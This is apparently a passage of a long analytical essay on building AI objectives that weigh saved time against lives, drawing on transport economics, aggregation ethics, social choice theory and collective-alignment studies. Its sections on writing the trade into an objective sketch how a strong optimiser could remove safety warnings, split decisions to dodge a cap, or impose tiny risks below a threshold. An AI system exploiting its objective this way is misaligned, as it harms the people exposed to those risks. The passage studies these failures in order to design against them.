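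The rates for speed limits and local travel differ by a factor of 5, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 2.2 or more. If one is right and the objective uses the other, k is 5, and the 1/k floor guarantees only 20% of the best available value. Using their geometric mean, about 280,000 hours, would guarantee 45% if the right rate lies between them. These guarantees apply to a government choosing between saving lives and saving time, but not to setting the speed limit itself, where the deaths are a harm that the policy causes.

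The speed-limit rate looks too low. If a road death costs 40 years of life, or 351,000 hours, the states valued an hour off the road at 2.8 hours of life or more, which makes sense only if driving is far worse than being unconscious. The federal rate for local travel puts it at 0.56 hours of life, which is much more plausible. But the federal value of a life may be too high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone warn that journals tend to publish only statistically significant estimates, which tend to be large. Their own state results averaged $1.14 million per life, but the three significant results averaged $2.31 million. If the same bias has doubled the federal value, correcting for it would reduce the gap between the two rates from a factor of 5 to 2.5.

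### Does a saved minute count?

All these rates treat 60 people who save a minute each as equal to one person who saves an hour. The Department of Transportation gives applicants a worked example in which trains at a level crossing hold up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each. A bridge would save travellers about 18,500 hours a year, worth $403,000. Seven people died at the crossing in ten years, so preventing the deaths is worth $9.59 million a year, 24 times as much as the time saved. At the speed-limit rate, preventing the deaths would be worth less than five times as much as the time saved.

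Critics of such sums think they exaggerate the benefit. According to Riley (2018), these critics would rather give substantial savings to passengers on a much faster train than very small ones to everybody on a busy road. Environmental campaigners favour this argument because it supports public transport over road building. *Size and sign of time savings* (Bates and Whelan, 2001) lists two of the main objections, that people can do less with small amounts of time and may not notice them at all.

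Surveys give the critics some support. An earlier British study concluded that saving five minutes on a journey outside work has negligible value. *Size and sign of time savings* reanalyses the data and agrees that they imply a lower value for small savings, but questions what this means. Daly, Tsang and Rohr argue in *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel* (2013) that surveys of imaginary choices are poorly suited to measuring small savings, and that researchers should look again at what travellers actually do.

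Governments have good reasons to use a constant rate anyway. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding and valuing the impacts of transport investment* accepts that its survey found a higher value per hour for larger savings, but applies the values for a ten-minute saving to savings of every size. Its main reason is that the values of a project's parts have to add up to the value of the whole. Suppose a city improves a road in 20 stages, each of which saves drivers one minute. If savings under five minutes are ignored, every stage is valued at zero, although the finished road saves each driver 20 minutes. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) makes a similar point, and adds that there is no persuasive evidence of where a threshold would lie. Austroads (2011), a review for the road agencies of Australia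 and New Zealand, found that both countries also value small and large savings at the same rate.

A small average saving can also consist of large savings for a few people. If a bus leaves every ten minutes, getting to the stop a second sooner lets one person in 600 catch an earlier bus and makes no difference to the rest. Among a billion people, 1.7 million would save ten minutes each, which adds up to the same 31.7 years. Where there is no bus to catch, people may just spend the extra second idly. Which of these happens is a question of fact that researchers can check for each project.

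Savings of time may matter even when they are too small to notice. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, each increasing an electric current by too little for him to feel. He gets $10,000 for every step up, so he always takes it, but at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that some of the steps must make him worse off, even if he can't tell which, because he goes from not screaming at 0 to screaming a lot at 1,000. Likewise, a thousand unnoticed one-second delays add up to about 17 minutes of a person's time.

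All this supports adding minutes into hours, but it leaves open whether hours spread across a great many people, a second at a time, can outweigh someone's life.

### Can small benefits outweigh a life?

Norcross thinks that enough small harms can outweigh a death. He argues that consequentialists, who judge an act only by how good its outcome is, should accept a claim he calls "life for headaches". It states that there is some finite number of mild headaches so large that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent them. This position is full aggregation, the view that any harm, however small, can outweigh any other if enough people suffer it. Norcross tries to make the claim less shocking by comparing it to speed limits. Most people think it is sometimes right to raise a limit, even though many people gain only convenience and a few people die as a result.

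T. M. Scanlon's best-known example points the other way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, and his crushed hand is getting agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If the rescuers wait for the match to end, his injury won't get worse, but he will be in pain for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, however many people are watching. On his theory, people must be able to justify a principle to each person separately, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

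In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post published during that year's tournament, the philosopher Bertram (2006) doubted that most people would agree. Scanlon had doubts about the theory behind the example. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation "seemed to me least satisfactory".

In an example from Frances Kamm, you can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think you should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, explain this judgement by the 50% chance of living that the coin gives each of the two people. If the sore throat decides who is saved, one of them loses that chance for the sake of a sore throat, and no number of sore throats could justify that. A system whose objective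 adds up benefits would never toss the coin, because the option that includes curing the sore throat always scores slightly higher.

However, few people want to reject aggregation altogether. Bourguignon and Mossé contrast these cases with a choice between saving one person from death and saving a thousand from full-body paralysis, where it seems right to help the thousand. Theories of limited aggregation are meant to respect both kinds of judgement. Voorhoeve (2018) sets out one version in *Balancing small against large burdens*. You first compare each person's claim with the strongest claim on the other side, and ignore any that are too weak by comparison. You then add up the remaining claims, weighted by strength, and help the side with the larger total.

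Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak by asking whether a person could decently put her own benefit before the stranger's. Someone with a brain tumour that causes debilitating headaches may spend her money on curing it, even if the same money would save a stranger's life, but someone with a slightly painful cyst on her hand may not. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes the same kind of test for public spending on health. Under this test, years of severe hip pain could probably compete with a child's life for the ministry's budget, but minutes in a waiting room could not, however many patients were waiting.

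### What the public thinks

Voorhoeve reviewed surveys in which people compared small harms to many with great harms to a few. Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many cures of a lesser illness would do as much good as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 36% gave a number for brain tumours but said that no number of cured cysts would be enough. Damschroder and colleagues asked 827 Americans about curing ten people of quadriplegia. By Voorhoeve's calculation, about 20% would cure the ten rather than everybody in the world with a paralysed foot, but would instead cure people with paralysed legs if there were enough of them.

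A third survey asked 642 British and Norwegian students about money. One in three would take £1 from each rich person, no matter how many there were, to give one poor person a large enough gain, but rejected the view that the worst off should always have priority.

So a substantial minority seem to believe in limited aggregation, while most people in the two health surveys gave a finite number even for the mildest condition. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Two of the samples were students, and he had to infer some of the shares from published totals. The appendicitis question also asked which option did more good, whereas Damschroder and colleagues found that people are much more likely to answer "no number" when asked whom to help.

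Voorhoeve offers two explanations of the minority's view, one of which would discredit it. People may feel that each extra cure matters a little less than the one before, so that the felt value of curing cysts approaches a ceiling below the value of ten lives. That would be a mistake, because the millionth patient's cure matters as much as the first's. But Voorhoeve finds little evidence for a ceiling. Our untrained sense of number seems to be roughly logarithmic, and logarithms rise slowly but without limit. In the European burden-of-disease survey, people barely reacted to the difference between 1,500 and 10,000 patients, which makes the explanation somewhat more plausible but doesn't show that there is a ceiling.

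The other explanation would mean that the minority are right. They may be imagining themselves in each person's position. Even the people with cysts should each agree that the stranger's life comes first, so nobody has a reasonable objection to saving it, and there are no such objections to add up. In the brain tumour case, people's reasonable wishes conflict, and counting them is a fair way to decide.

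Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking more small questions. If the minority are reasoning from sympathy, the benefits they think could outweigh a life in large enough numbers should be the same ones they think a person may keep for herself rather than save a stranger. They might also choose in a circle, preferring curing a thousand moderate ailments to saving one life, curing a million minor ailments to curing the thousand moderate ones, and yet saving one life to curing the million minor ailments. Someone who merely feels large numbers too weakly would not do this, because the value she gives each option would not depend on the alternative.

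If the result showed that these answers come from a misperception, developers would have reason to correct them, for instance by helping people grasp the numbers. If the answers instead reflected a considered moral view, developers would have reason to build an objective that can represent it.

### A chain of reasonable answers

Norcross's main argument for trading lives against headaches works by small steps. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but surely not worse than billions of headaches. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. Norcross then uses transitivity, the rule that anything worse than B must also be worse than whatever B is worse than, to conclude that some number of headaches is worse than a death.

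The same kind of chain links a lost life to lost seconds. It starts with one person who dies 40 years early. Each step halves the time each person loses and triples the number of people affected.

| Step | People who die early | Time each of them loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 1 | 3 | 20 years | 60 years |
| 2 | 9 | 10 years | 90 years |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2 weeks | 2,300 years |
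| 20 | 3.5 billion | 20 minutes | 133,000 years |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 1.2 seconds | 7.7 million years |

Many people would say that three people losing 20 years of life each is worse than one person losing 40, and that nine people losing 10 years each is worse still. They would say the same of each further step that triples the number of people and halves the loss. After 20 steps, about 3.5 billion people die 20 minutes early. But many of the same people would rather let that happen than let one person die 40 years early. They can't consistently hold all of these judgements and also accept that "worse than" is transitive.

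Norcross keeps the steps and gives up the judgement about the ends. Another response is to reject one of the steps, but then some loss must be worse than any number of losses half its size. Norcross thinks this is hard to believe even of death. It would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used a similar argument, about a continuum of pains from severe to mild, to challenge transitivity itself. On their view, a series of changes that each make things worse can together make things better. Norcross describes what this would mean for a runaway trolley whose driver can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then each option is worse than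 one of the others.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, objects that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption, and he doubts the comparison Norcross uses to make its conclusion more acceptable. Any argument of this kind also needs a chain that reaches its end. If each harm were worse than the last by a smaller and smaller amount, the harms could keep getting worse forever without becoming as bad as death. The chain of shortened lives avoids this problem because 30 halvings get from 40 years to about a second.

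The argument is a serious problem for any project that splits large questions into small ones. People find neighbouring options easiest to compare, and scales built from paired comparisons depend on those comparisons, so researchers will tend to ask about neighbouring options and let the model infer how the extremes compare. People can answer every small question confidently and still firmly reject the answer this produces for the large one. Better descriptions and more respondents wouldn't remove the conflict if people really hold all these views.

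How often researchers ask each question can affect what a reward model learns from the answers. Suppose that 90% of people make each of the three judgements about the trolley, and that researchers train a Bradley-Terry model on them. If they collect the same number of answers to each question, the model rates the death, the broken legs and the headaches as equally bad, because each is judged worse in half of its comparisons. If they never compare the death directly with the headaches, the model multiplies the 9-to-1 odds from the other two questions and predicts that 99% of people will say the headaches are worse, when only 10% do. If they include that comparison but collect only a tenth as many answers to it as to each of the others, the model still predicts 95%.

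Researchers should therefore ask about the ends of a chain as well as its steps. When people's answers conflict, researchers can show them the conflict and ask which judgement they would give up.

### Writing the trade into an objective

The simplest objective is linear: it multiplies the hours saved by a fixed rate and adds the result to the value of the lives. Its rankings never form a cycle, and it gives a project the same value whether a planner appraises it whole or in stages. A strong optimiser with a linear objective will look for changes that affect enormous numbers of people. Suppose an app with a billion users shows a safety warning that takes a second a day to dismiss. Removing the warning saves 101 million hours a year. At the federal rate for local travel, the system will remove it unless the warning prevents more than 161 deaths a year. At the speed-limit rate, the system will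 accept up to 811 deaths a year.

Giving extra weight to people who face great harm raises the number of small benefits needed to outweigh a large one, but enough small benefits still outweigh it. Voorhoeve describes a Norwegian proposal to count a QALY for someone with a large health burden as three times as valuable as one for someone with a small burden. Under that weighting, a very cheap treatment for a trivial complaint could still take priority over a life-saving operation.

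Absolute priority for life is the opposite extreme. The system compares options by the number of deaths and considers time only if the deaths are exactly equal. For a capable system they almost never are, because nearly everything people do slightly changes somebody's risk of dying, so saved time has no weight in practice. Suppose a two-minute safety check before every car journey would cut the risk of a fatal crash by one in a trillion. The system would require the check and look for others like it. If people make a billion journeys a day, the check prevents one death about every three years and takes 33 billion hours for each life saved, about 53,000 times the federal rate.

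Developers could instead cap the combined value of small benefits. For instance, time savings might never be worth more than 0.9 lives in any one decision. A strong optimiser could get around this cap by splitting one policy into ten decisions, in which time savings could together be worth up to nine lives. If the cap applies to all decisions combined, the value of saving time today depends on how much time the system has already saved, and eventually the system gives delays no weight.

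A threshold ignores gains and losses below a certain size. The Dutch government proposed a similar rule for health care, under which public spending on very minor ailments would end, however cost-effective the treatment. With a threshold of five minutes, a system could take 4 minutes and 59 seconds from each of a billion people, about 9,500 years in all, without any loss in its objective, and do the same again the next day. To prevent this, the system would have to add up the effects of all its decisions on each person, so that many trivial losses could together cross the threshold.

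Voorhoeve's theory avoids a fixed threshold, because whether a claim counts depends on what it competes with. But then no single list can rank all the options. A system that compares one life with a thousand moderate ailments, and then compares the winner with a million minor ailments, will end up treating the minor ones. If it starts with the moderate and minor ailments, it will end up saving the life. Voorhoeve argues that this isn't irrational, because curing minor ailments is a different act when the alternative is saving a life. A developer would still need a rule for choosing from all the options at once, and limited aggregation doesn't readily supply one. Van Gils argues that theories like Voorhoeve's work only when there are no more than two groups of competing claimants, and a health budget has many.

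### Tiny risks spread over many people

Voorhoeve's theory, as he states it, also doesn't cover risk, and policies mostly cause deaths by exposing people to risk. At the federal rate for local travel, a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth 38 minutes of saved time. Many people would accept a trade like that for themselves, but if five million people did, about five of them would die.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to have a headache for a whole day. He reasons that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Running that risk is in turn better for each of them than having the headache, and people show that they think so when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers.

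This argument has some force against absolute priority for life, because people who lived by that rule could hardly leave the house. It is weaker against limited aggregation, because the driver who goes out for painkillers takes a risk for her own benefit, while someone killed to cure other people's headaches gets nothing in return. You can think that people should be free to take risks for their own benefit and still refuse to impose risks on them solely for the benefit of others.

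The harder question is whether a tiny risk of death gives someone a tiny claim to protection or a share in a very large one. Bourguignon and Mossé discuss views on which a claim to a chance of living gets weaker as the chance gets smaller. If an AI system's objective is based on such a view and excludes risks below one in a million, the system can get around every protection for life. It could impose a risk of 0.9 in a million on each of eight billion people, and about 7,200 of them would die, but its calculations would include none of those deaths. Developers can prevent this by counting expected deaths across the whole population. But if they also give life absolute priority, the system will again sacrifice everybody's time to remove minute risks.

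An objective that has to handle risk therefore needs some finite exchange rate between time and expected deaths. The case for using one is strongest when the people at risk also save the time and would accept the trade, as many drivers do. It is much weaker when the risk falls on other people, such as pedestrians hit by drivers who no longer see the app's warning. Until researchers know why a sizeable minority reject such trades, a system that finds a way to save some people seconds by raising other people's risk of death should ask people to decide rather than apply a formula.

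## Pooling the answers of people who disagree

About a third of the students in the appendicitis survey said that no number of cured cysts would be enough, and most of the others named a number. Anyone who wants a single objective has to combine those answers, and the right way to combine them depends on why they differ.

Some of the disagreement is noise, because the same person might answer differently on another day. Some comes from factual mistakes. For example, a respondent might give hip replacement a low priority because she thinks a new hip wears out within a year. Some remains even among people who know the same facts and answer consistently, because they want different things.

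### More answers only remove the noise

Suppose 60% of the public would rather fund hip replacements than shorter waits, and the health ministry asks a random sample. The standard error, the typical gap between the sample's percentage and the true one, is about 5 percentage points with 100 respondents and 0.5 with 10,000.

Now suppose the wording of the question raises support for hip replacement by 5 points. That shift stays the same however many people the ministry asks. The two errors together typically total about 7 points in the small sample and 5 in the large one, so asking a hundred times as many people removes less than a third of the error. Mistakes of fact don't average out either. If a fifth of the public are wrong about how long a new hip lasts, about a fifth of any large random sample will be wrong too.

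Asking the same people the question again shows how much of the spread in their answers is noise, and telling them the relevant fact shows how much comes from factual mistakes. The rest is probably real disagreement, though it may include biases that nobody has identified.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard way of training a reward model treats respondents as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy readings of a single truth. When people really disagree, training the model amounts to combining their votes under some voting rule, and few developers say which rule they use.

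### Averaging exchange rates

Even a simple average depends on which units researchers choose. Suppose half the public think one life is worth 100,000 hours of saved time, and the other half think it is worth a million. The average is 550,000 hours per life. But if researchers convert the same views to lives per hour before averaging them, the result is equivalent to one life per 182,000 hours, about a third as much.

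The geometric mean, about 316,000 hours, is the same whichever way round the rate is expressed. When people really disagree, no single rate is right, so researchers have to measure the error factor (k) against each group's own rate. Here the geometric mean has a k of 3.2 for both groups, and no single objective can do better for both, however careful the survey. The resulting loss can be tolerable. If the ministry were splitting a budget between two goods with logarithmic returns, each group would think it had wasted about 15% of the money.

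Neither kind of mean works when some students answer "no number", because their rate is infinite. The median works as long as they are a minority, but it treats "no number" like any other high answer. An objective built on the median would therefore trade lives for cysts at some finite rate, and would not reflect the minority's view that no such rate is acceptable.

### One reward model for three groups

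Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Some of its oldest puzzles arise when researchers train a reward model on comparisons. Suppose the ministry has drafted three budgets, one favouring vaccination, one hip replacement and one clinics, and the public falls into three groups.

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
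|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Vaccination | Hips | Clinics |
| 45% | Hips | Clinics | Vaccination |
| 10% | Vaccination | Clinics | Hips |

The vaccination budget beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so a rule that picks whichever budget wins all its head-to-head votes would pick vaccination. But a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks the hip budget first. It predicts that 59% of people prefer the hip budget to the vaccination budget, when only 45% do.

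This happens because the model ranks options by their average share of the vote against all the others, which is known as the Borda rule. Vaccination averages 55%. Hips get 45% against vaccination but 90% against clinics, so they average 67.5% and rank first. Halpern and colleagues prove that the model follows this rule, assuming unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option its own score.

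Both rules are defensible. The hip budget is a reasonable compromise, since only 10% of people put it last, while 45% put vaccination last. Critics of the Borda rule say it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. But developers can switch between the rules without meaning to. Many clean their data by replacing the answers to each comparison with the majority's answer, and a model trained on the cleaned data ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example, this step alone would move the money from hips to vaccination.

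Training can also make a system almost certain to choose an option that has only a narrow lead. Developers choose how strongly to push a system towards high-scoring answers and away from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formula, at a strength of 10, a system that had proposed the hip and vaccination budgets equally often would propose the hip budget about 37 times as often as the vaccination budget.

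### Options that change the result

The clinic budget is nobody's first choice, but dropping it from the survey would make vaccination win by 55% to 45%. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the result. Adding six slightly different versions of the vaccination budget to the original three budgets puts vaccination ahead of hips again, because each version does better against the other versions than the hip budget does.

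This matters more for AI than for ordinary elections, because language models generate the options and tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an option less weight the more similar options there are. Somebody still has to decide which options count as similar, since a model might rate two vaccination budgets as almost identical when they serve different towns and residents would see them as very different.

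A real reward model can't set each option's score independently, because it also has to score options that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features that the options share, such as the number of deaths prevented. Ge and colleagues proved that a model of this kind can rank one option below another even if every respondent prefers it. The model uses the one set of weights that best fits all the comparisons, and a unanimous comparison may count for little in that fit. Their proof covers models that take a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extends it to some more complicated ones. The proof shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

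### What a single comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly. If 55% of people slightly prefer vaccination and 45% strongly prefer hip surgery, vaccination wins the head-to-head vote by the same margin as if everyone cared equally. Halpern and colleagues show that comparisons alone generally can't identify the option with the highest total benefit, even with only two options and unlimited data.

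Gölz and colleagues worked out how bad this can get. They put everyone's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which η measures how reliably people pick the option they like better. At an η of 10, if one option is better by a tenth of the scale, a person picks it 73% of the time. When η is large, the option that a reward model chooses can deliver 1/η of the best possible benefit or less. No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 2/η. If these formulas held at an η of 10, the best guarantee would be 20%, the same floor as for a k of 5.

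One rule that achieves the best guarantee is a maximal lottery, which chooses among options at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would be more popular on average. If one option wins every head-to-head vote, the lottery always picks it. The lottery matters when majorities go in a circle, preferring vaccination to hips, hips to clinics and clinics to vaccination, which can happen even if every voter is consistent. A reward model has to rank the three, while the lottery gives each some chance of being chosen. AI developers can train a system towards this rule without a reward model, by having it compete against versions of itself to produce the answers people prefer.

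Asking each person slightly more questions may help more than changing the rule for combining answers. If each person makes only one comparison, researchers can't tell an indifferent public from one split between two halves with strong, opposing preferences. With two comparisons each, and some assumptions about how preferences are structured, they can recover the mix of views in the population and then apply whatever rule they think fair, as long as they keep track of which answers came from the same person.

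### People who exaggerate

Once people know that strength of feeling counts, they have a reason to overstate it. Suppose nine people think a year of hip pain is as bad as losing 0.3 years of life. A tenth person agrees, but wants her own operation sooner and says 0.9. The average rises to 0.36, which can change the choice between surgery and vaccination when the two are close.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for rules under which nobody gains by lying. One is to hold a separate vote on each kind of decision the system will face and count only which side each person is on. Another is to pick a person at random and follow her values. They prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this random choice, so no one person has to get her way completely. They also show how to maximise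 total benefit while limiting how much any person or group can lose.

These results assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features, and that developers know what decisions the system will face. The basic conflict also remains, because a vote on each decision resists exaggeration by ignoring how much people care, and finding the greatest total benefit requires that information. AI representatives don't avoid the problem either. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested agents that negotiate for people and found that those instructed to be less cooperative or more verbose had more influence.

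### What large surveys have done with disagreement

The biggest collection of moral choices so far is the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had gathered about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players generally spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The large number of decisions makes random noise negligible, but it doesn't correct the bias from sampling only people who came across the website, many of whom were young men.

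In late 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. The standard error in a random sample of that size is about 0.2 percentage points, so even a small effect of wording would be much larger. Anthropic found broad consensus on most questions, and said that people differed mainly in how strongly they held their views. This consensus is reassuring about the direction of public opinion, but exchange rates depend on how strongly people hold those views.

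Other projects have tried to turn public input into instructions for a model, and most look for agreement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 Americans, from choosing the population to training and evaluating a model. The exercise used Polis, an online platform that favours statements appealing to groups who usually disagree. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but the statements that please everybody can be empty. For example, one resulting principle was to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

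OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same answers according to the company's written specification, and agreed with people about 80% of the time. Most of the mismatches concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result and rejected other proposals after an internal review. It concentrated on preferences that the participants shared, left their disagreements for later research, and didn't ask them whether the proposed changes matched what they meant.

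A follow-up study, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also kept people's reasons. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which produced about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion is that the answer should present both sides of the argument, and another is that it should take a clear stance. The full dataset preserves such conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

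On new answers, scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, but matched the order of two answers in the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. So a model can track the average fairly well and still be wrong about many individuals. The scores start from each criterion's average rating, so a criterion that half the raters give 10 and half give −10 has no effect on the scores, just like one that nobody cares about.

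### Looking for agreement underneath

Some disagreements might disappear if researchers asked better questions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested this idea with 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and a chatbot interviewed them about how an AI system should respond. If someone began with a slogan like "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. It then wrote up their answer as a short card, a step that 97% of participants reached.

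Next, participants read stories about someone who moves from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method originally for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a high-ranking value. Afterwards, 89% of participants said their own value was ranked fairly.

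The ranking also seemed to favor the values of people with relevant experience. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. This result is only suggestive because it covers one value on one topic.

The method may have produced some of the agreement. A language model wrote the stories, and its instructions were to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Such stories make the question leading, and adding participants wouldn't correct that. Researchers could check for this effect by also telling each story in reverse and seeing how many people agree with that version too.

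Klingefjord and colleagues say their method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose. Dividing a fixed health budget creates many such conflicts. People might agree that compassion is wiser than efficiency, but the health ministry would still need to know how many hip operations to give up to save one child's life.

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented another way to look for agreement, the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.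 Because the system predicts each person's ranking separately, its designers had to choose an explicit voting rule to combine the rankings. But a group can endorse a statement without settling which trade-offs it would accept.

### A parliament of moral views

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has applied several voting rules to imaginary health budgets. Its Moral Parliament tool gives seats to six common views in medical ethics, including the rule of rescue, which puts people in the most immediate danger first, and libertarianism, which favours letting individuals make their own health care decisions. Each project gets a score under each view, and the user chooses which voting rule the parliament uses.

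With equal seats and diminishing returns, how the parliament divides a budget for infectious diseases depends on the rule it uses. If the aim is the highest total score across all views, vaccine projects get slightly more than half the money. If the aim is to make the lowest score as high as possible, more money goes to antiviral drugs, which two of the views strongly favour. If the parliament must fund a single project, it picks vaccine outreach under both the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting. Giving more seats to utilitarians moves money towards vaccines, though less than you might expect.

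The projects are hypothetical, and the tool assumes that they all do roughly the same amount of good for someone who fully values what they do. Real programmes differ enormously in how much they achieve, and those differences could matter far more than the voting rule. Adding up scores also assumes that a point means the same to a libertarian as to a utilitarian. Still, a ministry could use the method to run its own survey answers through several voting rules. If the rules produce similar budgets, the ministry doesn't need to settle which one is fairest.

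### Whom to ask

Everyone pays for a public health service and might one day need it, which is a good reason to ask the general public how to trade one person's health against another's. But most people have never had severe hip pain and have to imagine it from a description of a sentence or two.

Patients know what their condition is like, but they often adapt to it and then tend to rate it as less bad than the public does. Suppose the public gives a year of severe hip pain a weight of 0.7 and patients give it 0.85. Using the patients' weight would halve the value of surgery, so the ministry would treat fewer of them. Patients also have an interest in the result, but so do the children who would benefit from vaccination, and they are too young to answer.

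Trained judges can learn what the numbers mean and answer consistently. This matters because, in the European burden-of-disease survey, people with the least education reacted least to the number of patients. However, consistent judges can share a bias, especially if the same people trained them all. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about the usual way of training chatbots, which relies on a few paid contractors instructed by even fewer company employees.

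As a compromise, organisers can convene a representative panel of perhaps a hundred people, chosen at random and balanced by things like age and region, and give them several days with evidence and experts. A panel that small has a standard error of about 5 points. But if deliberation removes a 5-point wording effect, the panel will be about as accurate as a survey of 10,000 people that still has that effect. This comparison slightly overstates the panel's accuracy, because members influence each other, and one persuasive speaker or a slanted briefing can shift the whole group.

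The ministry can use different groups for different tasks. It can ask patients to describe a year of hip pain, ask members of the public to make trade-offs based on that description, and have a panel deal with questions where the answers conflict. An AI company has a harder problem, because its product affects people in nearly every country, but OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, sees a wide gap in beliefs and priorities between the people who build and discuss AI and everyone else, and says that decision makers don't usually listen to the public's experience of AI.

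### Can pooling make an objective legitimate?

Even a perfect survey might not give anyone the right to act on its results. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences leave out people's reasons. One person may want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity, and another may want to protect it because free debate uncovers the truth. Each could persuade the other by explaining their reasons. A system that records only their rankings treats the dispute like a difference in taste. It also cannot distinguish a society that has learned slavery is wrong from one that has merely changed its mind.

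A separate objection is that in most of these exercises, a company held the power. It chose the questions, the participants and the pooling rule, and then decided which results to accept. Participants could not overrule it or vote it out. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough because those steps are hard to interpret.

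Designers of deliberative procedures reply that their methods do include reasons. In the moral graph study, 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, and their method scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. These are good signs, but they come from the method's designers, and they measure how participants felt about a process that had no power over them.

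Political theorist Hélène Landemore answers the objection about power more directly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing the questions to suit itself. But unless companies have to follow the assembly's decisions, they can still follow only the ones they like.

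This objection is less serious for a health ministry than for an AI company. Voters can remove the government that runs the ministry, so pooled answers only have to inform a decision someone already has the authority to make. If an AI system divides the budget, the ministry should publish the pooling rule and the disagreements along with the result, so voters can see what they are being asked to accept.

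## Putting the answers back together and checking the result

In 1990, officials in the US state of Oregon combined a public survey, doctors' estimates and treatment costs into a ranking of hundreds of medical treatments. They wanted to use it to decide what treatments the state would pay for under Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, but they threw out the first ranking. This is the best-documented attempt to use answers to small value questions to set a real public budget.

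The attempt began after Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. Oregon had stopped paying for organ transplants in 1987 so that it could spend the money on pregnant women and children. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, responded with a plan to insure everyone below the poverty line but cover fewer treatments (Bodenheimer, 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). A commission of eleven people would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to pay.

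### Oregon's formula

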